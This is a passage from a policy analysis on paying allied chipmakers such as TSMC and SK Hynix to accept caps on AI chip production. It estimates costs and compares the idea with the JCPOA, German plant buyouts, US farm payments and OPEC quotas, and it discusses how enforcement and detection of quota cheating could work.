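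Countries that benefit from such an exemption will defend it. In late 2025 India and Saudi Arabia led the opposition to a decision on feedstocks, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group. With chips, the loophole would be processors sold as graphics or server chips but used for AI. Governments would need to measure this use from the start, because the exempt industry would soon be large enough to resist new rules.

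### Germany's coal and nuclear plants

Germany has paid profitable companies to close lawful plants, as a chip buyout would. Its 2020 coal law promised €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, for closing their lignite (brown coal) power plants by 2038. The government negotiated these sums directly with the two companies. The European Commission, which reviews subsidies in the EU, then opened an investigation into whether the payments exceeded the profits the companies would lose, since rising carbon prices might have closed the plants anyway. It approved RWE's share in December 2023.

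The German government held auctions to close hard coal plants, which had many owners. In the first, in 2020, owners could ask for up to €165,000 per megawatt, but the average winning bid was about €66,000. The government paid roughly €317 million to retire 4.8 gigawatts, including a modern plant in Hamburg that had opened only five years earlier. The maximum price fell in later rounds, and owners who held out risked being ordered to close without payment.

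Auctions like these would not work well for AI chips, because TSMC would have no competitor to underbid it. Governments would have to negotiate, as Germany did over lignite, and they would know less than TSMC about what its future output would be worth.

Compensation for closing nuclear plants was less voluntary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered all its reactors to close by 2022. In 2016 its constitutional court upheld the closures but ruled that the owners were owed compensation for some of the electricity they had been entitled to generate and for certain investments. In 2021 the government settled for about €2.4 billion, of which €1.4 billion went to the Swedish state company Vattenfall, which had also brought an international arbitration claim. The payment for lost electricity was the forgone output multiplied by an agreed profit of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and a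 chip buyout would be calculated the same way.

Germany promised up to €40 billion for coal regions by 2038, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies. Taiwan and South Korea would probably want money for chip towns and suppliers as well as for the chipmakers.

### American farmers

The US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a model, paid farmers to produce less of crops such as wheat, cotton and tobacco. Prices had collapsed in the Depression, and farmers could not cut output together without government help. A tax on companies that processed the crops, such as flour and cotton mills, paid for the program.

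The law passed in May 1933, after farmers had planted that year's cotton, so the government paid about a million of them to plow up more than ten million acres. The price of cotton rose from about 6.5 cents a pound to about 10 cents, partly because the government also devalued the dollar and made loans against stored cotton. The harvest was still about as large as the year before, because farmers had plowed up their worst land and gathered more from the rest, and the weather was good. Congress added quotas and a penalty tax for cotton the next year.

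Chipmakers paid for idle wafers could respond in the same way, by giving up their least productive lines and fitting more computing power on the remaining wafers. Paying them for the computing power they did not produce would avoid that problem.

The contracts called for landowners to share the money with the tenants who had farmed the idle land, but landowners often kept it and evicted the tenants. In January 1936 the Supreme Court struck down the tax and the payments, ruling that Congress had used them to control farming, which the Constitution left to the states. Within weeks Congress began paying farmers for soil conservation out of general revenue instead. Courts now read Congress's spending power much more broadly, so the ruling would be unlikely to stop a chip buyout.

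### The CHIPS Act's limits on China

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is the only case in which allied chipmakers accepted a limit on capacity in return for money. A company that takes a subsidy must promise not to materially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 limits capacity growth to 5% at plants that make advanced chips and 10% at plants that make older ones. A company may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in the host country. If a company breaks the promise, the government can demand the whole subsidy back.

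South Korea asked for a 10% limit on advanced plants and did not get it, but its companies signed anyway. Samsung won about $4.7 billion and SK Hynix up to $458 million. TSMC won $6.6 billion.

These sums are a poor guide to what a cap would cost. The companies received the money to build fabs in the United States, and a promise to limit expansion in China was a condition. They could still expand everywhere else, and American export controls were already making growth in China difficult. Compensation for a cap on all their fabs would have to make up for the growth they lost.

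The US government may also change the terms afterward, as it did in 2025 when it converted much of Intel's unpaid CHIPS Act money into a government stake in the company. A foreign chipmaker would want stronger protection before giving up sales in return for future American payments.

### What a buyout would cost

A simple estimate of the compensation is the sales a company gives up each year times its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $187 billion a year. High-performance computing, which includes more than AI, brings in 68% of that, or $127 billion. If a cap cut that business by 30%, TSMC would lose $38 billion in sales a year. At its operating margin of 58.7%, the compensation would be about $22 billion a year.

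That is too low if TSMC has to keep paying for machines that stand partly idle. If TSMC saved no costs, it would need the full $38 billion. The figure is too high if TSMC can sell the spare wafers to other customers. If phone and PC makers took half of them at the same margin, the payment would fall to $11 billion. Higher prices for the remaining AI chips could reduce it further or eliminate it.

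A freeze would be cheap at first and then much more expensive than a cut. Suppose TSMC's high-performance business would otherwise grow 25% a year, well below the 41% by which the whole company's revenue grew over the past year. A freeze at today's level would then require these payments, again at current prices:

| Year of the freeze | Sales given up | Payment at a 58.7% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 billion | $19 billion |
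| 2 | $71 billion | $42 billion |
| 3 | $121 billion | $71 billion |
| 4 | $183 billion | $107 billion |
| 5 | $261 billion | $153 billion |

The five payments add up to about $390 billion. The operating margin suits this case better than it would suit a cut, because TSMC would never build the extra fabs or pay to run them. But the total depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and at 10% a year it would be about $128 billion. Governments and TSMC would have to agree on a forecast, though the industry's forecasts have often been far wrong, or adjust the payments each year to sales in comparable uncapped businesses.

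Here are the sums beside what Iran received and what governments paid in the earlier cases:

| Payment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's usable reserves | a little over $50 billion | once |
| Rise in Iran's oil and gas exports, two years after relief | $37 billion | a year |
| China's ozone project | $440 million | 1997–2013 |
| German lignite owners | €4.35 billion | once |
| German nuclear owners | €2.4 billion | once |
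| TSMC, 30% cut | $22 billion | a year |
| TSMC, freeze | $390 billion | first five years |

After a little over two years, compensating one company for a 30% cut would have cost more than the reserves Iran could use. The German lignite settlement equals less than three weeks of TSMC's current operating profit.

Compensating memory makers might cost less. Bernstein estimates SK Hynix's quarterly HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, or about $30 billion a year. Halving that would cost the company about $12 billion a year in profit at its 80% margin. But SK Hynix could use the wafers for ordinary memory, which has been about as profitable during the shortage, so it might need little compensation until ordinary memory became cheap again.

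Equipment makers would need a separate payment for their lost orders. If chipmakers cut their orders by $40 billion a year and suppliers had margins of about 30%, replacing the lost profit would cost $12 billion a year. Much of it would go to Japan and the Netherlands.

### Where the money could come from

Higher chip prices are the easiest source of compensation because no legislature has to vote for the money. They might cover most of the chipmakers' losses for the first year or two. American cloud companies and AI developers would oppose this because they would pay for it, and they have more influence in Washington than anyone else in the bargain. Higher prices also would not compensate chipmakers if the same agreement limited AI training and so reduced demand.

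Governments could guard against both outcomes with a contract that sets a reference profit for each producer. The government would make up any shortfall, and the company would pay back any excess. Chipmakers would gladly accept the guarantee but oppose the repayments. Britain uses a similar contract for wind farms, based on the price of electricity.

A levy on AI chips would raise money more predictably. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, so a levy of roughly 10% on those sales would have covered the $22 billion for TSMC. If chips were already scarce, much of the levy would come out of Nvidia's profit instead of its customers' budgets, so Nvidia would oppose it along with the cloud companies. Congress would also have to agree to send the proceeds abroad, which it did not do with the CFC tax.

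Compensation from public funds would be the hardest to defend. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies over several years, and compensating TSMC alone for a 30% cut would use up that much in less than two years. Taxpayers would be paying one of the world's most profitable companies to make less of a product that American companies want. Legislators who worry about the federal deficit would object, and so would those who want more chip factories at home. Taiwan and South Korea could pay their own companies, but they would then bear the cost of a cut that the United States requested.

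Governments have also rewarded disarmament with guaranteed purchases. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Electric utilities bought the fuel, so the program cost taxpayers little. AI chips cannot be converted in a similar way. A government that promised to buy unsold chips would own the computing power that the cap was meant to limit, unless it scrapped them. It could instead promise to buy ordinary processors and memory made on the wafers freed by the cap. That would protect chipmakers from a glut, but rival makers of ordinary chips would object to a subsidized competitor.

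Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, rather than money, to encourage them to join. The infrastructure would mainly be chips in monitored data centers, available for permitted uses. The offer resembles the nuclear bargain in which countries that give up weapons get help with reactors.

Guaranteed access to chips would be worth something to governments. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with about 260,000 of its chips, worth perhaps $8 billion to $10 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 each. A guaranteed share of that size would matter more once a cap made chips scarce. American AI companies would oppose it because the chips would come out of their supply. The treaty's training limits would also make the chips less valuable to the countries receiving them. Access would not compensate the shareholders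 of TSMC and SK Hynix, who would still want cash.

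## Enforcement and withdrawal when the capped parties are allies

Any bargain over money and limits depends on what each side can do when the other stops complying. The JCPOA gave Iran's partners a quick way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback, and gave Iran nothing comparable, though the United States was the first to leave.

### How snapback worked

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and the JCPOA attached to it set out the procedure. A participant that thought another was breaking the deal would first complain to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sat. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter. The complaint could then go to foreign ministers for another 15 days, to a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, or to both. The commission had up to five more days to consider the opinion. A participant still dissatisfied after these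 35 days could, if it considered the breach "significant non-performance", stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

After a notification, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one in the first ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, six old sanctions resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

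The UN Security Council normally has to pass a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto it, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, the Council voted instead on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could end the relief with a single veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to save it. Iran could avoid this if it fixed the problem within 30 days of the complaint and the complaining state confirmed it. The arrangement was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

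Snapback could only hurt Iran. As a participant, Iran could file complaints, but its own notification would have led to the same vote, and if the vote failed, the sanctions would have fallen on Iran. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran's only remedy was to stop meeting its own.

### From compliance to war

According to UN Security Council (2018), the IAEA's February and May 2018 reports found Iran within the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and stockpile. President Trump left the deal on May 8 anyway, objecting that its limits expired and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He did not use the deal's complaint procedure. The Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran, after which American sanctions returned.

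The other parties could not make up for the sanctions relief that Washington withdrew. Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to let European firms trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year. In May 2019 the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, and in July Iran exceeded both the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit. It resumed enriching uranium at Fordow that November, and reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at 60%, which contained roughly ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its measure for one bomb.

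In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement and that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States bombed three of the sites on June 22. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process to restore UN sanctions (The Algemeiner, 2025, *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions*). South Korea had to put forward the resolution to continue sanctions relief because it held the Council's presidency, and then abstained. The resolution got four of the nine votes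 it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*), so nobody had to use a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count a week later, and the sanctions returned that weekend. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, pointed out that the United States had attacked during negotiations and said, "We have no reason to trust Americans when it comes to negotiation" (United Nations, *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*).

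Snapback worked as designed, but enforcement has been weak. Russia, China and Iran say that snapback was invalid and that the Council's role ended in October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

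The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and on June 18 Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that set aside 60 days for talks on the nuclear program and sanctions (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium. The United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). American officials insisted that they could revoke any benefit at any time (JNS, *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*).

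On July 7 the Treasury withdrew permission for Iranian oil sales after Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News, *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*, 2026). Iran called the withdrawal a "clear violation" of the memorandum (ANI, *Iran Condemns US Revocation of Oil Sanctions Waiver*, 2026). Fighting resumed, and the 60-day period ended on August 17 without a deal.

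The two governments have since communicated through mediators, beginning at the UN in September, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). As of December 4 they had no direct talks planned. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before they meet. Vice President JD Vance's team says it will not make concessions to get a meeting, according to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*. Qatar has proposed a smaller exchange, in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz and nuclear talks would begin, according to Xinhua. On December 5 Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations.

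Iran's terms have become harder since its first sanctions relief stopped. In December 2015 it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia before it got the main relief. In November 2026 its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, insisted that none would leave the country under a deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Payment the payer cannot take back

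A producer state that accepted a chip cap in exchange for American money would face the same risk Iran did, that a new president could abandon the deal. The JCPOA was not a treaty, so a new president could leave it without asking the Senate. A treaty would offer only a little more security, because presidents have left those too. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

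Chipmakers could get better protection than Iran had if the US government signed contracts with them directly. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. TSMC or SK Hynix could likewise sue over a missed payment. Iran had to rely on the International Court of Justice, which in October 2018 ordered the United States to lift sanctions affecting humanitarian goods and civil aviation. Washington responded by announcing it would end the 1955 treaty on which Iran had based its case.

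The parties could also exchange concessions in small installments, as they did before the JCPOA. Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight payments over six months while inspectors checked its compliance. If either side had cheated, the other would have lost only a few weeks' worth of concessions. A chipmaker that had given up a new fab would need more protection, probably a deposit with a neutral trustee that paid out automatically if Washington stopped paying.

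Washington could not easily take back compensation that chipmakers received through higher chip prices. But prices would stay high only while the cap restrained every large producer, so chipmakers would rely on their rivals' compliance instead of on Congress.

### A day against several years

The Treasury issued a license for Iranian oil sales on June 21, 2026, that was due to run until August 21, according to Reed Smith's *OFAC revokes Iran General License X* (2026). OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) canceled that license on July 7, gave traders ten days to finish sales already under way, and required any money owed to sanctioned Iranian parties to go into blocked accounts in the United States.

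Restoring chip production takes much longer. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal output, although it still had its staff and machines. An advanced wafer then takes three to four months to make, and about sixteen weeks pass before the finished AI chip ships. A chipmaker that reordered a canceled lithography machine would wait a year or more for it. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another year or two to reach full output.

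| Time after the deal collapses | Iran's oil relief, July 2026 | Chip production after a cap (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | New sales are illegal | Managers order idle lines to restart |
| 10 days | Last permitted sales end | Engineers are still testing machines |
| 6 weeks | Already over | A fab that kept its power and staff is running almost normally |
| 8–9 months | Already over | That fab's first extra AI chips ship |
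| 12–18 months | Already over | Reordered lithography machines arrive |
| 3–5 years | Already over | A fab canceled under the cap reaches full output |

In North Korea, a freeze did more lasting damage to unfinished reactors than to a working one. In 1994 the country froze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The oil often came late, and the consortium building the reactors never finished them. When the deal collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea restarted its small working reactor within about two months. Two larger reactors, which it had left half built for eight years, had decayed beyond repair. TSMC, with nearly 20 fabs under construction, would be in a similar position if a cap stopped work on them.

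Experienced engineers are also hard to replace. Japanese companies stopped competing to make the most advanced processors more than a decade before Rapidus, Japan's new chipmaker, was founded in 2022. As a result, Rapidus depends on technology from IBM and hired many engineers late in their careers. If it meets its 2027 target for mass production, Japan will have needed about five years to return to advanced chipmaking.

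Iran permanently gave up much less. It kept its surplus centrifuges in storage, and about 18 months after its first breach it was enriching uranium to 20%. One exception was the core vessel of the Arak reactor, whose openings it had to fill with concrete.

Allied chipmakers would probably ask to store their excess capacity, as Iran did with its centrifuges, and to keep the idle lines powered and staffed at the payer's expense. Those lines could ship extra AI chips again within nine months, somewhat less than the year of warning the JCPOA's negotiators wanted from Iran. A longer delay would require chipmakers to dismantle lines or abandon new fabs, and they would want far more security in return.

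The deposit a chipmaker needs is roughly its yearly compensation multiplied by the years it would take to recover. At the $22 billion a year estimated for a 30% cut in TSMC's high-performance business, the deposit would be about $16 billion if the lines could restart in nine months and $88 billion if they took four years to rebuild. If a freeze had made TSMC give up 25% growth a year for five years, it would be missing about $153 billion in annual profit, and a four-year recovery would require a deposit of more than $600 billion. No government is likely to put that up. These figures somewhat overstate the deposit needed, because chips would stay scarce while everyone rebuilt, and the existing fabs could charge more.

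### The temptation to exceed a quota

Suppose a chipmaker sold a product for $100 before a cap and it cost $34 to make, in line with TSMC's gross margin. If demand has an elasticity of 1, a 30% cut in output would raise the price to $143, and one extra unit would bring a profit of $109. Compensation at TSMC's operating margin, based on the old price, would be about $59 per unit given up, so a company that sold the extra unit and lost that payment would still gain $50. The gain would be larger if governments had already reduced compensation because prices were high.

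Oil producers, too, are tempted to exceed agreed limits. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC's members together exceeded their production targets 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. Targets tend to follow what members want to pump anyway, so even when members comply, they may not be producing much less than they otherwise would.

Private companies can complicate enforcement, as they have in Kazakhstan, which is not in OPEC but accepts quotas under the wider OPEC+ agreement. In March 2025 it produced about 1.85 million barrels a day against a quota of about 1.47 million, after Chevron and its partners expanded the Tengiz field. Kazakhstan's energy minister said the government could not order the foreign companies running its largest fields to cut back. Taiwan and South Korea could pass laws that their chipmakers would have to obey, but their governments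 would also collect taxes on the profits from overproduction.

OPEC asks members that overproduce to make up for it with deeper cuts later, but they often fall behind on those cuts too. Its most effective penalty has been to flood the market. Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in mid-1985 while other members cheated. It then gave up and raised production, and the price of oil fell by more than half in 1986. A chip cap exists to limit computing power, so its members could not punish a cheat by making more chips.

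### Penalties for an ally

The simplest penalty is to withhold compensation, but that would not be enough in the example above. If the chance of detection is p, the payment lost is $59 and the fine is F, cheating is unprofitable when p × (59 + F) is more than 109. The fine for each extra unit would have to exceed $62 with a 90% chance of detection, and $159, more than the selling price, with a 50% chance. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund uses a simple version of this penalty, which can deduct a fixed sum for each kilogram that a country uses above its limit.

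Withholding machines, parts and engineers would hurt more. After the American export rules of October 2022, US toolmakers pulled their staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days. YMTC survived, partly by turning to Chinese suppliers, but TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have no comparable alternative. Cutting off servicing would also stop legal production, including phone chips and the AI chips that American companies are allowed to buy. Refusing only new machines would be more proportionate and would slow the offender's growth. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to take part, as they did with controls on China.

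Tariffs on all of an ally's chips would mostly hurt American buyers. A tariff on only the chips above the quota, set high enough to remove the extra $109, would take away the profit without raising the price of permitted chips. In practice, the United States could instead bar unlicensed chips from its data centers.

Expelling an offender would make sense only if outsiders did worse than members. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after rejecting its quota and could still sell its oil to anyone. An expelled chip producer could likewise make as many chips as it wanted, unless members agreed to buy only from one another. That rule would be powerful while most AI chip buyers are American, but it would require American companies to go without chips from Taiwan or South Korea.

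Someone would also have to decide when to impose these penalties. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would govern by consensus, so either could block a penalty, including one against itself. Copying the JCPOA's snapback would instead let either impose one alone. Taiwan could hardly accept that a complaint from Beijing might cut off TSMC's machines. South Korea would worry about complaints from Washington, because Micron, an American company, competes with South Korean memory makers and the US government owns part of Intel. If Micron exceeded its quota, the allies would have to punish the United States, which nobody did when it left the JCPOA.

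The European Union has tried a similar voting rule among friendly governments. Its members promised to limit their budget deficits, but in 2003 their finance ministers suspended action against France and Germany, two of the largest members. In 2011 the EU changed the rules so that fines would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted to stop them. In 2016 Spain and Portugal had clearly broken the limits, but the European Commission, which had to propose the fines, recommended setting them at zero. No country has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Automatic deductions from the next year's quota or payment might work better, because a technical body could calculate them without asking ministers to condemn an ally.

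### Whether chips are easier to police than enrichment

Cheating on a chip cap should be much easier to detect than secret enrichment. Iran built Natanz without telling the IAEA, and an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. Iran then built Fordow inside a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009. A state could not hide an advanced fab, because one costs tens of billions of dollars and needs bus-sized extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML. ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year, and its engineers install and maintain them.

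Public data would also make a large breach by producers in Taiwan or South Korea hard to explain, though they could not prove a small one. Listed companies in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, and South Korea's customs service reports chip exports every ten days.

A chipmaker is more likely to cheat by mislabeling wafers inside a declared fab. TSMC can make about 2 million 3 nm wafers a year. If it recorded 2% of them as phone wafers but used them for Nvidia's Rubin chips, those 40,000 wafers would yield about 250,000 chips, using the conversion in Chiam and colleagues' estimates. Each Rubin chip needs eight stacks of HBM, so the scheme would also require 2 million unrecorded stacks and the packaging for them. TSMC would need help from a memory maker, a packaging plant and a chip designer, probably in three countries. The fraud would also take months, so inspectors comparing the counts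 at each stage could catch it before the chips shipped.

The ozone treaty shows why a small number of suppliers matters. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, which had promised to stop making the chemical. Small, illegal plants were apparently supplying foam makers. China cracked down and emissions fell, but the cheating had gone on for years. This kind of cheating would be harder with advanced AI chips, which can't be made in small workshops.

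Detection has not been OPEC's main problem, which weakens this argument. Consultants estimate each member's output every month, and the overproducers are usually well known. They continue because the other members are unwilling to accept the losses that punishing them would bring. Chip quotas would be easier to enforce than oil quotas in one respect. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips are made for a few American designers, so a fab can't profit from breaking its quota unless one of them places the order. Washington could stop most cheating by policing Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, without penalizing an ally.
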